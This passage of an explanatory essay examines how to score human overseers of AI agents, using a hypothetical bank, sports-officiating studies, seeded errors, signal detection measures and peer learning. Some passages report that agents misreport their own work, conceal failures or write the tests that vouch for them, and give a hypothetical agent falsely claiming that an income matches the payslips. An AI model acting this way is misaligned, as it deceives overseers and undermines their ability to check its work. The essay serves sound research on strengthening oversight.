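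Even a recorded approval may be hard to judge. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. If the log includes only the command, the reviewer will know no more than the overseer did. If the reviewer also sees the damage that followed, a reasonable approval may look careless.

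A click also doesn't record the overseer's reason. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach. Similarly, if Eva blocks a write, the log doesn't show whether she misread a payslip or thought the manual was wrong. Without her reasons, the bank couldn't apply the European exception for manifest errors.

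Some products let people attach comments to an approval, which would help. But Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which developers accepted code co-written by AI faster than code written by people alone, and with fewer recorded comments. If that happens elsewhere, later reviewers will have less information to work with than appeal judges do.

### When overseer and reviewer read the same AI's account

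The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often relied on material an agent had produced to judge its work. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, skimmed its summaries, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although agents had written some of the tests. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. These shortcuts save time, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that agents can misreport their own behaviour, including by concealing failures.

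Suppose the bank's agent reports that an income of 4,200 matches the applicant's payslips, when it has read someone else's. Eva approves the write because of the report. The senior reviewer reads the same report and upholds her decision, so her score doesn't count the mistake. Ben shared his reviewers' blind spot because they had trained him, but here one wrong report can mislead people who have nothing else in common.

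Appeal judges rely on a record that usually contains evidence from two opposing sides, and each side has a reason to point out what the other left out. Nobody at the bank argues against the agent's summary, so agreement between an overseer and a reviewer is weaker evidence that the decision was right than agreement between two courts. The bank could give its reviewers the payslips instead of the summary, but each review would take longer.

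### Who objects, and how soon mistakes show

In most civil cases, whichever side loses can appeal, but the bank's loan officers contest only blocks, not approvals. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people now commonly oversee agents they are also using for their own work. In that situation, there may be nobody else to object to either a block or an approval. Selection would therefore distort AI overseers' scores more than judges', unless the organisation itself chose which decisions to review.

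A failed test or a missing file can reveal within minutes that an overseer was wrong to approve an action, whereas courts seldom get independent evidence of whether a ruling was right. An organisation could use such cases to check its reviewers as well as its overseers, but only for mistakes that come to light. If an agent exposes a password, the harm may come months later, and perhaps nobody will trace it back to the approval.

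AI systems can also be right so often that the score rewards people for not checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI systems becomes harder and more expensive as the systems become more reliable. Suppose only 5 of the bank's 1,000 proposed writes are bad. An overseer who approves everything makes 5 errors, while a careful one who blocks 4 of the bad writes but also 10 sound ones makes 11. Even perfect reviewers who checked every decision would overturn the careless overseer 0.5% of the time and the careful one 1.1%.

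Judges seldom have such an easy way to score well, because cases that reach a judgment usually have some merit on both sides. The bank could partly fix its scoring by counting wrong approvals more heavily than wrong blocks, if wrong approvals do more harm.

### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis offers field evidence of how people respond when an AI system can overrule them. From 2006, players at many top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call on whether a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras and software, then settled the challenge on a screen that the whole stadium could see. Its average error is 3.6 mm, while a tennis ball is 67 mm wide.

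*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) compares tennis umpires' original calls in 109 men's matches before players could challenge calls and 589 matches afterwards. The comparison was possible because tournaments were already recording matches with Hawk-Eye before challenges began. It covers 16,812 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

Before players could challenge calls, umpires called 13.9% of these balls wrongly. The rate fell by 1.1 percentage points after that, but the fall was not statistically significant after adjustment for the difficulty of the calls and other differences between points. On serves within 20 mm of a line, the rate of mistakes rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 22.9%. Umpires called 49% of the closest balls in, up from 42.8%. They made fewer mistakes on balls that were just in and more on balls that were just out.

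This is probably because the two mistakes have different consequences. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, Hawk-Eye can correct the call and the challenger wins the point. If the umpire wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped and can't resume. The umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, which often infuriates one of the players.

Among tournaments with matches in both periods, the shift was about 30% smaller than in the headline figures and was not statistically significant, so differences between tournaments may explain some of it.

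In the February 2025 version of the study, Almog and colleagues also estimate how much umpires minded being overruled. Their model gives the umpire 1 point for a correct call and 0 for a wrong call that nobody challenges. If Hawk-Eye overturns a wrong call, the umpire gets 1 point because the right answer prevails, minus a penalty for being caught. The estimated penalty for wrongly calling a ball out was 1.374, which makes the overturned call worth −0.374. A correct call was therefore worth 1.374 points more than this mistake when it was overturned, compared with 1 point more when it went unchallenged, so they concluded that umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. An overturned "in" call was worth about 0.1, which was not significantly different from zero.

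The 37% applies only to mistakes that Hawk-Eye overturned. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so making one became only about 17% worse for umpires on average. With these figures, an umpire would call a ball in if they thought it had more than about a 45% chance of being in, instead of 50%.

The estimate has also changed a lot between versions. An earlier version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), put the increase at 100%, and the November 2026 version omits the estimate. The change in umpires' calls is better established than any figure for how much they minded.

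The theory that fear of reversal does no harm when reviewers are accurate holds only if all overturns are equally unpleasant, as the tennis case shows. At the bank, an overturned approval causes more trouble than an overturned block, so Eva might block too much even if her reviewers were perfect.

But Hawk-Eye was nearly always right, so umpires rarely had to choose between the correct call and the one that would survive review. The study therefore can't show whether they would have followed a mistaken reviewer, as Eva might follow the manual. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly to highly accurate systems, because people can reasonably dispute a less accurate system's reversals or blame the system for them.

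The men's tour also didn't use Hawk-Eye to grade umpires during those years, so the umpires changed their calls without any formal score. A score might have had a stronger effect. But the umpires' mistakes were shown to a stadium, and overseers of AI might respond less because few of them face that kind of public exposure.

In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), study co-author Daniel Martin says that final decisions were far better with Hawk-Eye even though umpires' own calls had shifted. Players could have nearly any bad call corrected immediately. The bank's reviewers see only a small share of decisions, so if scoring overseers by overturn rates made their first decisions worse, most of the extra errors would go uncorrected.

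### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire judges whether the pitch passed through an area called the strike zone. Players can challenge the call, and a camera system decides. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that players challenged 8,447 calls by late August, about four per game, and that the system overturned 53.6% of them. But umpires were wrong on only about a fifth of the pitches near the edge of the zone. A team loses a challenge if the call is upheld, so players have a reason to save their challenges for calls they think are wrong.

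In 2026, the zone that umpires actually called moved closer to the machine's than the trend since 2015 would predict. Mistaken strike calls on pitches outside the zone fell by a third to a half, depending on the type of pitch. Mistakes on pitches inside the zone mostly stayed the same, but rose by 36% for changeups. In signal detection terms, umpires needed more evidence to call a strike, but their ability to tell apart pitches on either side of the edge didn't improve more than the earlier trend predicted.

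The league changed its official definition of the strike zone at the same time, so umpires may simply have been following the new rule, as lower courts may when the Supreme Court changes its doctrine.

After an overturn, umpires tended to shift their calls near the same edge in the direction of the correction, but the change was no longer detectable at the start of their next game. The data don't rule out a small lasting effect. If overseers respond the same way, they may learn little from individual overturns, and the bank would also need to explain the patterns in their mistakes to them.

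### Blame for overruling an AI

Overseers might also get more blame for wrongly overruling an AI system than for wrongly following it. This could distort their decisions even if reviewers were perfect and checked everything. Suppose Eva still values being right at 1 point, but an overturned approval costs her 1 point and an overturned block costs her 3. If *p* is the chance that approving is right, she does better to approve when

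*p* − (1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*) − 3*p*

which simplifies to *p* > 1/3. She would approve a write even if she thought it was 60% likely to be bad. If wrong approvals attracted the heavier blame, she would block writes that she thought were 60% likely to be sound.

There is only indirect evidence about which of these is more realistic. Almog and colleagues describe a study of bail courts by Albright, who separated the effect of an algorithm's recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The recommendations gave judges less to lose from lenient decisions, possibly because a judge who releases someone on a system's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong. But the study measured judges' decisions, not how much other people blamed them, and it didn't compare wrongly following the advice with wrongly rejecting it.

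An experiment on teachers suggests how to test this. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, researchers showed teachers in Greece the same student work with the same incorrect grade, and told some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. They wanted to see whether the teachers would correct it. To study blame in a similar way, the bank could show its senior reviewers the same mistaken decision, tell half that the overseer had followed the agent's recommendation and half that the overseer had rejected it, and ask how serious the mistake was. If reviewers judged the rejection more harshly, overseers would have a reason to approve writes they doubted.

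## What would measure an overseer's judgement better?

When overseers are scored by overturn rate, the later reviewer's verdict counts as the right answer. The bank can test whether an overseer is right, and not just whether reviewers agree, by mixing in some decisions whose answers it already knows.

### Seeded errors

Suppose the bank deliberately adds ten bad writes to each overseer's queue every month. One records a monthly income of 4,200 for an applicant whose payslips show 2,400. If the overseer approves it, the bank's software stops it from going through. The share of these seeded errors that the overseer blocks doesn't depend on how accurate the reviewers are or which decisions the loan officers contest. By the formula used earlier for random samples, distinguishing a 90% catch rate from a 70% one takes about 62 seeded errors per overseer, or roughly six months' worth.

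Many airports already test their security officers this way. Software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer spots it. Under EU rules, officers whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

The planted images don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 of them. The officers found 34% unrealistic, either because the item was in an impossible position or because no terrorist would hide it there. When items were projected onto loose belongings in a tray, they found 65% unrealistic. Officers at that airport were catching 88% of planted items, which probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. But officers who catch more planted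 items also do better in certification tests, so the catch rate can still help compare officers.

The bank could make its tests more realistic by copying bad writes that caused trouble in the past, but it can only copy the ones somebody noticed. If nobody at the bank checks the dates on payslips, the tests won't include an out-of-date one, and Ben's blind spot will stay hidden.

Some kinds of mistake are also easy to leave out of a test. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The bank should therefore sometimes remove a payslip instead of changing a number.

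A test also needs items with nothing wrong in them, so that blocking one counts as an error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that the bank could copy. For each scientific paper, the AI reviewers get one clean copy and three copies with planted errors, which range from subtle to blatant.

The bank could compare two overseers fairly only if they faced the same seeded errors or equally difficult ones, because difficulty can vary widely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, so the results did reflect skill, although one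 group had only seven people and the other six.

The catch rate also depends on how much people have time to check. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs against company accounts. It caught a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. An overseer with two minutes for each write might do badly for the same reason.

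Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving overseers who miss a seeded error a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes. The monitoring is also subject to *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. Overseers might start looking for signs that a case is a test instead of checking it for mistakes.

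### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine catches and wrong blocks without confusing skill with caution. Let *H* be the share of bad writes that an overseer blocks, and *F* the share of sound writes that the overseer blocks. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. Then

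*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*Sensitivity*, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the overseer tells bad writes from sound ones. It is zero for someone who blocks both equally often. The *criterion*, *c*, measures how much evidence the overseer requires before blocking. A low *c* means the overseer blocks readily.

Suppose two overseers, Farah and Greg, each see 50 bad writes and 950 sound ones.

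| | Farah | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| Bad writes blocked | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
| Sound writes blocked | 95 (10%) | 19 (2%) |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0 | 0.76 |
| Bad writes approved | 5 | 15 |
| Total errors | 100 | 34 |

A perfect reviewer who checked every decision would overturn 10% of Farah's and 3.4% of Greg's. Greg scores far better on this measure, yet he lets through three times as many bad writes. They are almost equally good at telling bad writes from good ones (their sensitivity), and differ mainly in how readily they block.

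Greg wrongly approves 10 more writes than Farah, and Farah wrongly blocks 76 more than Greg. Farah is therefore the better choice if a wrong approval does more than 7.6 times as much harm as a wrong block.

The bank can also tell Greg to block on weaker evidence, and a clear instruction may be enough. If his *d*′ were low, he would need training, more time or better information. An overturn rate can't show whether an overseer requires too much evidence before blocking or has a low *d*′.

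In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI overseers told sound recommendations from flawed ones, and separately how readily they rejected them. Five models judged another model's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending model seemed to give about its own checks. When it gave none, the overseers were right 80% of the time and rejected 39% of the sound recommendations. When it gave a detailed account, they were right 70% of the time and rejected 60% of the sound ones. Their *d*′, which measures the ability to tell sound from flawed, was 2.4 without the account and 2.7 with it, so their accuracy fell because they had become more suspicious, not because they had become less able.

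The overseers made wrong rejections partly because they couldn't tell which restaurant each customer review described. Labelling the reviews greatly reduced these errors. So if Farah blocks too many sound writes, the bank should check how it presents the evidence before it blames her.

The AI overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they saw, so this experiment provides little evidence about errors that are hard to find. It also didn't test people.

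Sensitivity, as measured by *d*′, isn't always independent of caution, either. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports an experiment in which 31 airport security officers inspected images both normally and with instructions to flag bags more readily. Their *d*′ was lower when they flagged more readily, although their ability had presumably not changed. The formula for *d*′ assumes that the evidence varies equally among bad and harmless items, but it varies more among bad ones because some prohibited items are obvious and others are very hard to see.

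An alternative measure allows for this with a number *s*, the spread of the evidence among sound items divided by its spread among bad ones:

*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) · [*z*(*H*) − *s* · *z*(*F*)]

In a further experiment with 124 officers, Sterchi and colleagues estimated *s* at about 0.5. If *s* were the same at the bank, Farah would score 2.43 and Greg 1.96, and they would no longer look equally skilled. Bad writes probably vary in difficulty too, from a swapped digit to a forged payslip, so the bank would have to estimate its own *s* before treating two overseers with the same *d*′ as equally skilled.

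### Blind second review

The bank can't seed errors on questions that it can't answer itself, such as whether an applicant's second job is likely to last. It still needs a second opinion on these questions, but it can make that opinion more independent by using a *blind second review*. The reviewer sees the agent's proposal and the applicant's files, but not the overseer's name or decision, and makes a fresh decision. If the reviewer and overseer disagree, a third person decides based on the evidence, without knowing who made which decision.

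This would remove some of the problems that Jennifer Broder found with RADPEER scoring at Lahey Hospital. Orenstein reports in *Peerless Review* that the radiologists scored a colleague's reading of an old scan after forming an opinion from a newer one, and that they knew whose reading they were scoring. Reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading have less reason to be lenient, and those who haven't seen the first decision can't defer to it.

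The third person also prevents many false reversals. Of Ana's 1,000 reviewed decisions, the reviewers overturned 30 that were wrong and 38 that were right. Suppose a blind reviewer disagrees with her on the same 68, and a third person settles 95% of them correctly. That person would overturn 28 or 29 of the 30 wrong decisions but only about 2 of the 38 right ones. Most of Ana's overturned decisions would then be real mistakes. With only 68 files to settle, the third person could spend an hour on each and phone the employer.

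The 20 mistakes that Ana and the blind reviewer both made would still go unnoticed. If all three people followed the same mistaken manual, they would also agree on the wrong answer about second jobs. The bank would have to let the third person depart from the manual when the evidence justified it. Eva would then have less reason to decide against her own judgement, because she could expect a good argument to succeed.

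Blind review takes more work than an ordinary check because the reviewer has to redo the overseer's work. It is also easy to undermine. If the bank sent mostly blocked writes for review, reviewers could guess what the overseer had decided. They could also learn the decision from files that showed whether the write had gone through. The bank would need to choose the files at random and show them as they were before the decision.

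### Recording how sure the overseer was

An overturned decision counts the same whether the overseer was certain or thought it was a close call. The bank could ask overseers to record their confidence, and score that as well.

One common method, the *Brier score*, takes the difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0), and squares it. Lower scores are better. Suppose Eva thinks there is an 80% chance that approving a write is right. If she says so, she can expect an average penalty of

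0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

If she claims to be certain, her expected penalty is 0.20, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25. She does best by giving her honest opinion, but only if the bank scores her against the truth. If it scores her against reviewers who she thinks have a 30% chance of favouring approval, her best answer is 30%, so the score again rewards her for predicting the reviewer.

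When people do state their confidence, it may be a poor guide to whether they are right. In the programming experiment, participants missed 43 of the hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Between the two rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence was no better a guide afterwards.

Time spent on a task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also tended to rate their own checking as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded. But finding and fixing a defect takes time, so not all of the extra minutes reflect more careful checking. And if the bank rewarded slow decisions, overseers could wait before clicking.

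Confidence may still be useful for some overseers. In Chen and colleagues' study, one AI model was about 94% confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% confident when it correctly accepted one. Another model was 16 points less confident when it was wrong. The bank could use seeded errors to find out which overseers are less confident when they are wrong. Confidence ratings would also help it estimate *s*, because they show what each overseer would have blocked with a stricter or looser criterion.

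Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation. For example, Eva could enter the income she reads from the payslips before she sees the agent's figure. This would make her less likely to accept a wrong figure just because it looks plausible, and it would leave a record of her independent judgement. It would also slow her down, so the bank might require it only for large loans.

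### Credit for escalating

Overturn rates usually cover only approvals and blocks, but sometimes the best decision is to pass a case to someone with more time or knowledge. An overseer who gets no credit for escalating has a reason to guess. But if every escalation earned credit, overseers could score well by escalating everything.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an auditor who can send an AI system's answer for a fuller check. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a penalty for a false alarm, and bears a cost for every check. Suppose the bank gives an overseer 10 points for escalating a bad write and takes away 1 point for escalating a sound one, and the effort of escalating is worth half a point. If *q* is the chance that the write is bad, escalating is worthwhile when

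10*q* − (1 − *q*) − 0.5 > 0

or when *q* is above about 14%. The bank can raise or lower this threshold by changing the points.

Like Bastani and Cachon's research, the model implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as bad answers become rarer. If 5% of writes are bad, the reward for catching one has to exceed 29 points to make it worthwhile to escalate a write without a specific reason to suspect it. If 1% are bad, the reward has to exceed 149 points. Overseers can usually investigate before they escalate, but that also takes effort. Seeding errors would help because overseers would still see bad writes regularly and could earn credit for catching them.

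The bank may also want to reward escalations that turn out to be unnecessary. If Eva escalates a write because she thinks the manual is wrong about second jobs, she has done something useful even if blocking the write is right. Someone then has to judge whether she had good reason to escalate, much as someone has to judge whether an error is manifest under the European standards for judges. That judgement could also be mistaken, but it considers her reasons and not only whether the reviewer agreed with her.

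### From scoring to peer learning

Some radiology departments have stopped scoring disagreements and now use them for teaching. In *peer learning*, radiologists submit mistakes, difficult cases and excellent readings, and discuss them in small groups of specialists. At Lahey, nobody at the meeting learns who made a mistake.

Lahey's radiologists reported 64 discrepancies in ten months of scoring with RADPEER, whose scores are unreliable. In ten months of peer learning, they reported 488 discrepancies and 396 "great calls". Reported discrepancies probably rose because the radiologists had become more willing to report mistakes.

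Lee (2022), in *Pearls and Pitfalls of Peer Learning*, writes that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that scored peer review measures radiologists' performance accurately or has a meaningful effect on it. Lee also cites a survey of 742 radiologists, nearly half of whom said that peer review didn't teach them enough. Only 4.2% of those invited replied, and dissatisfied radiologists may have been more likely to reply. Neither the survey nor Lahey's figures show that peer learning reduces diagnostic mistakes.

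Staff at the bank could discuss disagreements about second jobs at a monthly meeting, without naming anyone. If Eva's argument persuaded the others, the bank could correct the manual, whereas an overturn rate would only have counted her decisions against her.

The main worry about peer learning is the loss of accountability. David Larson, who developed one of the early programmes, acknowledges that some people hesitate because it doesn't produce the numbers that administrators and outside bodies often want. Peer learning also relies on people to submit cases, so the meetings might never reveal that one overseer was making far more mistakes than the others. The number of cases submitted can't serve as an error rate, because it would penalise the people who were most open about their mistakes.

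Lane Donnelly, the chief quality officer at Stanford's children's hospital, argues that hospitals should assess individual competence separately from the discussions meant to improve everyone's work. The bank could do this by using seeded errors to identify overseers who need help, and keeping what people say in the meetings out of their appraisals.

Overseers would have to believe that the bank was keeping the two apart. Broder's department never used its RADPEER scores for anything, but many radiologists there were still very anxious about who might see them. On its *RADPEER* page, the American College of Radiology announces a replacement that combines peer review and peer learning on one platform. That may be convenient, but it could make it harder to reassure radiologists that cases they submit for teaching won't count against them.
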